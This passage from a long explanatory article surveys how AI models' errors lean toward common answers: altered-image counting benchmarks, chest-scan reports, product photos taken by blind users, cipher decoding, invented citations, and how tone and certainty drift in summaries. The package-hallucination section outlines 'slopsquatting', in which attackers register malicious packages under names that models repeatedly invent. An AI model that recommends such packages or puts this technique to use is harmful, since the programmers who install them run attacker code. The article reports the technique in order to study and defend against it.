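Free descriptions also contain such pairs. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) examined descriptions of 500 COCO photos by LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Invented objects often formed common pairs, and they clustered in and around words that depended little on the image. When the researchers tried to make the model rely more on the image by emphasising words that the image made more likely, it recognised more objects but also invented more.

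*ReactBench* (2026) tests the effect by deleting an object from a picture, and models often still report the object. The benchmark uses a language model to sort these errors by whether the missing object was part of something visible, had a role in what someone was doing, or belonged to the scene. The sorting model's instructions state that co-occurrence caused the error, so the sorting describes the errors but can't confirm their cause.

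### Counting the ears on a rabbit

Counting provides a cleaner test, because the usual answer and the visible answer are both exact numbers. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair is normal, and they edited the other with an image generator to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a giraffe with five heads. They checked every pair by hand. The canonical answer is the usual number for that kind of thing, such as two ears for a rabbit.

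They tested 16 vision-language models with reasoning switched off, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. For each image, 25 people who had passed a screening test also gave an answer, and the majority was right for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones.

Each question had four options, including the correct and canonical counts. On altered images, the models chose the canonical count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time. The canonical count therefore made up 77% of errors (39.1 / 50.5), compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

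The answer options could have prompted some of these answers, so the researchers also asked the questions without options. The models were right 46.8% of the time and gave the canonical answer 39.3% of the time, which made up about 74% of their errors. The even-spread baseline is much lower here because the models could have given any number.

A model that miscounts by one would sometimes give the canonical answer by accident, but it should miss in the other direction about as often. In fact, all other wrong answers together were far rarer than the canonical one. Undercounting doesn't explain the pattern either, because models gave the canonical count more often when it was too high (64–67% of the time, after the edit removed a part) than when it was too low (22–36%, after the edit added parts). The prior may fill in a missing leg as it fills silence in a recording, because nothing there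 contradicts it.

The strength of the effect also depends on the subject. Models gave the canonical answer for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered buildings, probably in part because insects have a fixed number of legs, while a cottage can have any number of chimneys. The difference is not all due to the prior, because bugs also have more parts to count, and accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

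### Tests of the cause

Alzahrani and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to see what drives the canonical answers. These are the average effects on the altered images, in percentage points, for the multiple-choice questions:

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the subject "animal" instead of, say, "parrot" | 16 | almost no change | almost no change |
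| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the altered region | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The first result shows that the question doesn't need to name the parrot, because the model can recognise it from the picture. The researchers go too far in concluding that the knowledge must come from the vision side. The model could identify the parrot from the picture and then get the number of legs from its language model.

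Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise but leaves its parts countable, so the gain supports the idea that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. The test is weak because a sharp leg or feather still shows that the subject is a bird. The warning raised average accuracy only to 53.8%, so most of the errors don't come from a simple assumption that the image is normal.

The attention experiment tests whether the model has the visual evidence but gives it too little weight. Attention to the altered region was 35.2% higher for correct answers in one model and 19.6% higher in another. These are only correlations, so the researchers multiplied the attention weights on the region by a factor α in selected parts of the network, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. With α = 3, a region that had 10% of the attention gets 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

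All 14 models improved, by 3.3 points on average, even though they received no new information. But the researchers tried 12 settings per model and kept the best, so the gain is an upper limit for those settings. The method also needs someone to mark the altered region first.

None of these changes closes more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered images. The results are consistent with recognition triggering a prior, but they don't show where most of the effect comes from.

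Two other studies suggest that the missing information is often inside the model. *NoLan* (2026) found that, for COCO photos in which LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated an object, the model's image encoder alone could usually detect whether the object was present. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suppressed internal components in five models and cut object hallucination by up to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points. The 76% reduction is much larger than any effect in *CounterCount*, but it is the best case, and the task was to say whether an object is present. As with Whisper, a successful intervention at one point in a model doesn't prove that the error starts there.

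### Five-legged mammals

An earlier benchmark found an even stronger bias toward the usual number. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added one leg to each animal in pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals, then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and about 94% of the wrong answers matched the animal's usual number.

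Every edit added exactly one leg, so a model that tended to miss one leg would give the same answers. The removals in *CounterCount* are stronger evidence against that explanation. The difference in accuracy between the two benchmarks is hard to interpret because their models, subjects and edit sizes differ.

The benchmark also covers logos, flags, board games, optical illusions and patterned grids. Across all seven kinds of task, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of responses matched the usual answer. Removing the background, or replacing it with something very different, raised accuracy by 21 points and cut biased answers by 41 points, so many of the biased answers seem to have become other mistakes. The models apparently also have some difficulty with counting that the prior had masked, and removing its influence would not be enough to make them reliable.

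The grids show that a model can form an expectation from the image itself. Vo and colleagues invented the grids for the test, so the models could not have learned their contents beforehand. One cell in each grid broke the pattern of the others. When models miscounted the shapes in that cell, 56% of their answers were the number that the pattern implied.

A simple classifier identified the number of legs from the image encoders' output with 95.26% accuracy, which again suggests that the model receives this information. The classifier's task was easier, though, because it was trained only on that question.

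The two benchmarks gave different results on model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models were more biased, while in *CounterCount* the larger versions were less biased in every family except Gemma 3. The image generators show a similar bias when drawing. Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five in its logo.

### Altered images and ordinary ones

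Few people will ever photograph a five-legged dog, so it is fair to object that these tests are unnatural. Altered images are useful because they separate the usual answer from the visible one, but they can't reveal how often a model errs in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of photos show an unusual count and the average *CounterCount* accuracies carry over to them. The overall error rate would be:

0.99 × 8.4% + 0.01 × 50.5% = 8.8%

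The errors on unusual photos add less than half a point to the 8.4% that the models get wrong on normal ones.

A model can score high on ordinary accuracy without using the image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced pictures with noise, and models still averaged over 95% on its normal questions. The canonical answer is usually right, so relying on it causes errors in the unusual cases, which in medicine are the ones a scan is meant to find.

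### Normal reports for abnormal scans

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that write reports from real three-dimensional chest scans. One system, CT-CHAT, gave 28.9% of patients the same report, which described a normal scan. The report radiologists repeated most covered only 0.8% of patients. Part of that gap comes from wording, since radiologists can describe a normal scan in many ways.

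The missed findings are stronger evidence. The systems mentioned 0–9% of the abnormalities present from the rarest quarter, compared with 19–30% from the most common quarter. These errors are mostly omissions, so CHAIR, which counts only invented objects, would not count them. The reports still read well, and an AI judge gave them high marks for radiology style.

A better image encoder barely helped a conventional report-writing model detect abnormalities. Its F1 score stayed between 0.184 and 0.193, while a simple classifier's rose from 0.385 to 0.512 with the best of three encoders. The scans evidently held information that the report-writing model didn't use, much as in the tests with altered images.

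The researchers' own system first detects abnormalities, then gives the list to a language model along with reports from similar cases. The system's reports mentioned 63% of the rare findings and 62% of the common ones. But its detector also gives rare findings extra weight in training, which offsets their low prior, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of separating detection from writing. The system also had a higher share of false alarms than CT-CHAT. Averaged over the kinds of abnormality, about 40% of the findings it reported were correct, compared with 49% for CT-CHAT.

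### Photos taken by blind people

Blind people use vision-language models to identify food, medicine and household goods, often from blurred or badly framed photos. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 product photos that blind people had taken. Sighted people could identify every product. A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety.

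| Model | Clear photos | Poor photos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% |

Accuracy falls as the evidence weakens, as the Bayesian account predicts, but any recogniser would do worse on a blurred photo, so the content of the errors is more informative. Molmo called a carton of O Organics almond milk "Horizon Organic", a different brand, apparently because it had read the word "organics". The prior can also help. When a photo showed only part of the name on a packet of Tide Pods, GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the rest correctly. Garg and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers named a more common product, so their study doesn't measure how often the prior caused the error.

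They also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of such tools. One user's tool identified canned pears as peaches, to which the user's husband is severely allergic. Others reported that tools described garlic powder as turmeric and gave medicine names that were not on the packet. These errors are plausible and close to the right answer, but users also reported stranger ones, such as green beans described as spark plugs.

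On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), users rated how often they encountered missing information at 3.8 on average, and completely invented descriptions at 2.7. But more than half of them rarely or never checked a description with a sighted person. They would be more likely to notice a missing flavour than a plausible wrong one, so the ratings probably understate the frequency of invented descriptions.

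## Text: likely answers in place of correct ones

When language models decode a cipher with a known key, the probability of the hidden sentence has made a large difference to their results. It should make none, because the key fully determines the sentence, whereas a blurred photo or a noisy recording leaves some doubt about what it contains.

### A bridge of their owl

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a short program could solve. Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy".

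The researchers started with 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, so that this example became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third set, they shuffled the words in each sentence of the second, keeping only the first and last in place.

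GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Other tasks showed the same pattern, to very different degrees:

| Task for GPT-4 | Correct when the answer was likely | Correct when it was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
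| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

These scores show that unlikely answers are harder to get right, but not what the model writes instead. To find out, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similarly spelled word that was grammatical but unexpected, so they could predict the likely wrong answer in advance. In a coded sentence about building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". It also changed "otters" to "others", and "beige" to "big" in "a beige responsibility". Both models gave the expected sentence more often than the correct one.

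The coded versions of "owl" and "own" differ by one letter. Nearly all of the input fits both sentences, and the model's learned probabilities outweighed the letter that distinguished them. The same tendency is useful when the unlikely word really is a typing error.

When the key was unfamiliar, GPT-4's answers had much less to do with the input. For a shift of 10, its answers averaged 68 single-letter edits from the correct one, compared with about three for a shift of 13. Many of these answers were well-known quotations. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Whisper makes much the same kind of error when it transcribes noise as a sign-off.

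Words from the instructions also appeared in the answers. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", a far rarer word in English but a likely one after a request to decode a cipher.

Counting produced a similar gap. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list contained 30 letters and 17% of the time when it contained 29, presumably because people write "30" more often than "29". The 97% probably overstates how well GPT-4 counts, since a model that answers "30" for any list of about that length will be right about lists of 30 without counting.

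### What reasoning models changed

Those results describe models from 2023. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. On the cipher, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most likely sentences and 47% of the time for the least likely.

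Both scores are much better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. The error rate fell from 49% to 8% on likely sentences, but only from 87% to 53% on unlikely ones. The remaining errors were therefore more concentrated on unlikely answers.

A second effect, the advantage of common tasks over rare ones, did mostly disappear in o1. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. On the same tests, o1 scored about equally well on the common and rare versions, but gaps appeared when the tests were made harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift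 of 12, except when the sentence was a likely one.

One task can be harder for a model than another even when its accuracy on both is nearly the same. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second letter, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter version. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

By late 2024, models made far fewer errors, and rare tasks reduced their accuracy mainly on hard items. On ciphers, however, they were still much less accurate when the correct answer was an unlikely one.

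Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o, which doesn't have o1's reasoning training. In December 2024 they tested it on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded all the English texts and 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% and 32%. The more common shift apparently helped only with real words, which fits their explanation that the model had memorised how particular words look in a common cipher.

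They also asked GPT-4o to write out a table of letter substitutions before giving its answer. The tables were correct, but the model didn't reliably apply them. With a shift of 3, it got 80% of the English texts right and 6% of the nonsense ones (encoding and decoding combined). A bias toward real words would explain the difference, but nonsense words also break into more and rarer tokens, which could lower accuracy too. This experiment doesn't separate the two causes. McCoy and colleagues had matched the number of tokens when they replaced words in their second set of sentences.

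Reasoning training did not make early models reliable at ciphers in general. On the nine ciphers in *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), o1 solved 41% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, solved 45%.

All of these models are now old. A current model can write and run a decoding program, so how likely an answer is has almost no effect on the result. Published tests that separate likely from unlikely answers seem to stop at models from 2024, and a new test would probably need much harder items to produce enough errors. In the counting tests on altered photos, however, models from 2026 still lean heavily toward the usual answer when their reasoning is switched off.

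### Invented references lean toward prominent researchers

Unlike a cipher, a factual question doesn't contain its answer. The model must have learned the answer, and it learns common facts better. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures, it was right 99% of the time for the group mentioned most often online and 23% of the time for the group mentioned least often.

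Wrong answers about people are hard to study at scale because someone has to work out where each one came from. References in scientific papers are easier to study, since a cited work either exists or doesn't. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 produced were entirely fabricated, as were 18% of GPT-4's.

In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in several databases and finally in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and the researchers count only the increase as invented references. By August 2025, this increase amounted to 0.39% of references on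 the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

This method can't identify which references are invented, so the comparison of authors uses probabilities. If 1% of references failed the search before chatbots and 1.5% do now, a reference that fails now has a one in three chance of being invented. A regression uses these probabilities to separate the traits of invented references from those of ordinary mistakes.

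Author names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match a known researcher, so many of the names are probably made up too. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field.

That lean is stronger than frequency alone would produce, because a model that named researchers exactly as often as papers cite them would credit about the same mix of people in its invented references as real references do. The excess suggests a sharpened preference for familiar names, which low-temperature decoding or preference training could cause. Some of the excess may also come from how Zhao and colleagues matched names to researchers. They accept a match only if the citing paper is close in subject to the named person's work, and an invented name is more likely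 to pass that test by accident if it belongs to someone with a large body of work.

The real references in the same papers also leaned more toward prominent researchers than those in similar papers did. This fits the claim in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* that models are biased toward highly cited papers even more than people are. It could also mean that authors who don't check their references tend to cite famous people anyway.

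*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details. It cites an analysis of 100 false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were total fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong fields.

Plausible references are hard for reviewers to catch. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

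### Package names that an attacker can register

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that almost anyone can publish in a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A single command installs a package by name, and the installation can run the package's code. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist. To see whether the false names were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times:

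- 43% of the false names came back in all ten runs.
- 39% never came back.
- The remaining 18% came back in some runs but not others.

The first group makes an attack possible. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, note a false package name that keeps recurring, and register a package with that name that contains malicious code. Anyone who later gets the same recommendation and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack wouldn't work if models produced random strings, because there are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters and a registered one would almost certainly never come up again.

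A harmless trial showed that people or automated systems do install packages that models invent. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending "huggingface-cli" and published an empty package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems also download new packages, so the number of misled programmers was probably lower.

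Most of these errors persist without random sampling, and the false package name is often the model's most likely output. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python. With default settings, 24.7% of the packages they named did not exist. When the models always took the most likely token, the rate was still 19.3%. Spracklen and colleagues tried to stop models from choosing improbable tokens, and the rate of false names rose slightly.

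The rates have since fallen, at least for the best models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. The 2024 average for open models was 21.7%, but the one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%.

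The invented names were still heavily concentrated. All five models invented the same 104 names, which are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct false names but account for 42% of the false mentions. These 104 names came up 26 times each on average, compared with fewer than twice for the others. Every model answered each prompt only once, so the repeats come from different prompts or different models.

Churilov suggests that some shared inventions begin in tutorials and posts that use a package's informal name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, give examples that fit this, such as "pil", the name programmers type in their code to use an image library whose package is called Pillow. The familiar name is more common in text about the software, but it is the wrong one to install. JavaScript is another source of confusion, since 8.7% of the false Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected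 are real JavaScript packages. Deleted packages explain only 0.2%.

The overlap with informal names also complicates the measurements. A program that imports "PIL" is correct, although no official package has that name. When Churilov removed such cases and checked the remaining names against the live registries, every model's error rate fell by about a fifth.

Checking that a package exists is not enough protection. Half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged, including "pil", were already registered on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov found at least 23 recommended names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

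Attackers have registered few of the newer false names so far. Of Churilov's 2,282 names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of names shared by all five models was accidentally made public during that time, with no visible effect on registrations. But the test was too small to reliably detect a rise smaller than one from 1% to about 10%.

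How easily these errors can be exploited also depends on the programming language. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on Rust, whose packages are called crates. They found similar error rates across models and four recurring patterns. For example, models sometimes treat part of Rust's standard library as a separate crate. But using a false name in Rust code doesn't download anything, because the programmer must also list the crate in a separate file. The error is therefore harder to exploit than in Python, though just as structured.

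Models often have the information they need to avoid these errors. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether a given package was valid, three classified their own earlier output correctly more than 75% of the time. But asking DeepSeek Coder to check its own recommendations and try again lowered its error rate only from 16.1% to 13.0%. Further training on valid answers lowered the rate to 2.7%, but the model's score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

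### Errors without a favourite answer

The 39% of false package names that never recurred are evidence that not every error is a stock answer. Spracklen and colleagues also found that 81% of the distinct false names each came from only one of the 16 models.

They also measured how many single-character edits separate each false Python name from the nearest real one. Nearly half were at least six edits away, which they take as a sign that the names are more random than typing errors would be. But spelling is a poor guide to plausibility. "Huggingface-cli" is four edits away from "huggingface", yet it is an obvious guess for anyone who knows that "cli" stands for command-line interface. Closeness can also mislead, because the registries are now so crowded that 81 of Churilov's 104 shared names are within two edits of some real package.

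Wrong answers about obscure people can look arbitrary too. The cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf was born on December 14, 1960, but GPT-4 gave the date as November 16, 1960. Nothing obvious favours November 16 over any other day. The theory of guessing predicts a wide scatter of wrong answers for this kind of fact, although the model got the year right.

Arithmetic gives a clearer counterexample, because the familiar wrong answer is known in advance. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which gives 490.2. The formula closely resembles the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. GPT-4 answered 457.6, which is neither the correct result nor the 622.4 that the Fahrenheit formula would give.

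Sometimes a model replaces a likely correct answer with an unlikely wrong one. When asked to join the first letters of seven words, which spelled "UNCLEAR", GPT-4 wrote "UNCLERA". A preference for probable text would have helped here, since the correct answer was a common word. The error has all the right letters, with the last two swapped, so most of its content comes from the input.

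## Whether errors lean toward dramatic content

Most of the errors described so far lean toward text that is common in the context. A stronger claim is that errors lean toward violent, threatening or sensational text more than the training data would predict. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) comes close to this claim, arguing that language models have absorbed the dominant patterns of human emotional writing and that the resulting deviations grow as a conversation gets longer.

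A proper test needs three numbers:

- **E** is the share of a model's errors that are dramatic.
- **N** is the share of dramatic text that the same model writes in the same context without the input.
- **T** is the share of dramatic text in training data from similar contexts.

The excess of drama in errors is then a product of two ratios:

E / T = (E / N) × (N / T)

Suppose that dramatic content makes up 10% of the relevant training text, 15% of what the model writes without input, and 18% of its errors. Dramatic content would then be 1.8 times as common in errors as in the training text. A factor of 1.5 would come from the model's general tendency to overproduce dramatic content, and the remaining factor of 1.2 from something specific to errors.

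Comparing an error with other speech is misleading unless the contexts match. Whisper added its sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller" after a speaker described the fire department rescuing a father and a cat. That sentence is far more violent than most online speech, but it might be much less unusual among sentences that follow a mention of calling the fire department.

No published study seems to have measured all three shares. The nearest evidence comes from retelling and summarising, where researchers can check whether the output is more dramatic than the source text. Most of this evidence shows models making text calmer, but threats and scientific claims are partial exceptions.

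### Retelling a story many times

Psychologists study how stories change by having each participant retell the previous participant's version, as in the telephone game. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran five such experiments on the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT. They gave it material from earlier studies of people, asked for a shorter summary, and fed the summary back in. Each experiment had five of these chains, each with three steps.

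They measured the proportion of each kind of content that survived. The differences are in percentage points:

| Content ChatGPT kept more often | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Other statements about a product | 52 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Negative statements that are not threats | Neutral statements | 7 |
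| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |

The effects for threats and social information are large, and they all match the direction found in people. But most of the experiments used a single story or product report, so the five chains are repeated runs on the same material. The threat result may also reflect what was useful to the reader rather than a bias toward threats. The material included a report on an invented running shoe, for a friend who was thinking of buying it, and one statement said that the strap could cause sprained ankles. A sensible summary for a buyer would keep that warning and drop a remark about how the company customises its shoes.

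Keeping a true detail is also not an error. The experiments come closest to testing invention when the story is ambiguous, as when a man "taking" an old woman's bag could be either helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively, as people had. A model fills this kind of gap from its prior, and in stories a man who takes an old woman's bag may well be a thief more often than a helper.

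Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the results to the training data, where they think dramatic content is widespread because people prefer to pass it on. If so, ChatGPT's output would be about as dramatic as its sources. They did not measure the training data, so the experiments can't show whether the output was more dramatic than the sources.

In later chain experiments that measured tone, drama mostly declined. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 human-written texts and asked the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. A classifier scored each version from 0 to 1 for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language). Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased, and settled at a higher level in the two freer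 tasks.

To estimate where a chain would end up, the researchers fitted a line relating the score after 50 steps to the score at the start:

end = I + s × start

Applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s). With invented values of I = 0.01 and s = 0.1, a text that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.09 after one chain and 0.019 after two, and approaches 0.011. Under a related theory, which Perez and colleagues mention but don't adopt, chains of Bayesian learners converge on the learners' prior. If so, a long chain is a rough way to find out what a model writes when the original input no longer matters, which is the N of the comparison above.

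Training models to be polite may not fully explain their low toxicity scores. Perez and colleagues compared chatbot versions of two models with their base versions and found no large difference in where toxicity and positivity settled, although toxicity was drawn to its end point more strongly in the chatbot versions. They suggest that filtering the original training data may already have removed much of the unpleasant text. A story with a low toxicity score can still be violent, since it can describe a murder in polite language.

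Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, they asked it to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent, and they ran each chain 100 times. One experiment used a social media post about changing jobs, written at five levels of emotional intensity. A language model rated the results from 1 to 7. The most intense post, full of capitals and exclamation marks, fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending lower than two posts that had started out calmer.

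Another experiment gave the same post different emotions. After 100 steps, the rating model still chose the original emotion for 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones, but for 32% of the hopeful posts and 4% of those expressing disgust. The high figures overstate how much feeling survived, because the rating model had to choose one of five emotions and could count a flat text with a trace of worry as anxious. When Gemini was instructed to rewrite the final message for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the others became hopeful.

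These results are compatible with the earlier ChatGPT results, because a summary can mention a sprained ankle in a flat tone. Models may well preferentially keep threatening facts while toning down the language around them.

### Calmer news and bolder science

Summaries of real news show the same combination. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, took 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets and had three web browsers summarise each one. Automatic classifiers labelled the articles and the summaries in the same way:

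| Share of texts with | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative language | 49.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Some anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Some fear | 77.6% | 65.3% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Strong fear | 13.7% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Clickbait or sensationalism | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Every measure fell in every browser. Some of the drop may come from length, since a short text has fewer chances to sound angry. Fear fell least, and on average 11.7% of the articles without fear received a summary that had some. When the researchers read 70 of the articles that had gained fear in all three browsers, they found that the summaries had usually condensed a conflict or threat and lost the hedging around it. In one case the article began by saying that a fire was under control, and the summaries began with the fire breaking out. (The fear labels are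 also the least reliable, matching human judgment in 74% of a small sample.)

The table describes whole summaries, and most of their sentences were accurate. Studying the errors would require rating the invented sentences separately. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences, Xia and colleagues found nine with made-up claims, far too few to say whether inventions are more dramatic than the articles they appear in.

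Summaries of research go the other way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They looked for three signs of a conclusion broader than the original:

- The summary drops a limit on who or what the finding covers.
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present, so that "was frequent" becomes "is common".
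- It turns a description into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion by this definition. When models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly broader than the originals, but those from the three Claude models were not. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for a medical journal (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

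Almost all the errors were overgeneralizations. ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

LLaMA 3.3 summarised one trial by calling the drug dulaglutide an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original had said only that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary leaves out almost everything a doctor would need to know, and overstating a drug trial this way could do real harm. This is a clear case of structured error, but it is weak evidence that errors lean toward dramatic content, because the summary is not sensational.

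If models pull text toward a middling default, that could explain both why angry news articles become milder and why cautious scientific abstracts become bolder. Ghafouri and Ferrara also ran their chains on ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very hedged to absurdly certain. On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

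One result from Peters and Chin-Yee fits this idea badly. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, although a lower temperature should bring a model closer to its default. They varied the temperature for only some of the models, so the result may not be general.

The lean toward dramatic content may also come partly from the sources. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of research articles. Except in the social sciences and humanities, authors tended to state their main result more firmly in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A model that learned about research mainly from abstracts would therefore have learned from the firmer claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another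 possibility, that models rely too heavily on unqualified statements.

### Where image loops settle

Image generators can be tested with much less instruction about tone. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected one, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a short prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the generator drew a new one from that description. This continued for 100 rounds, according to Gizmodo's *AI image generators default to the same 12 photo styles, study finds*. One starting prompt described someone alone in nature finding an old book in a forgotten language.

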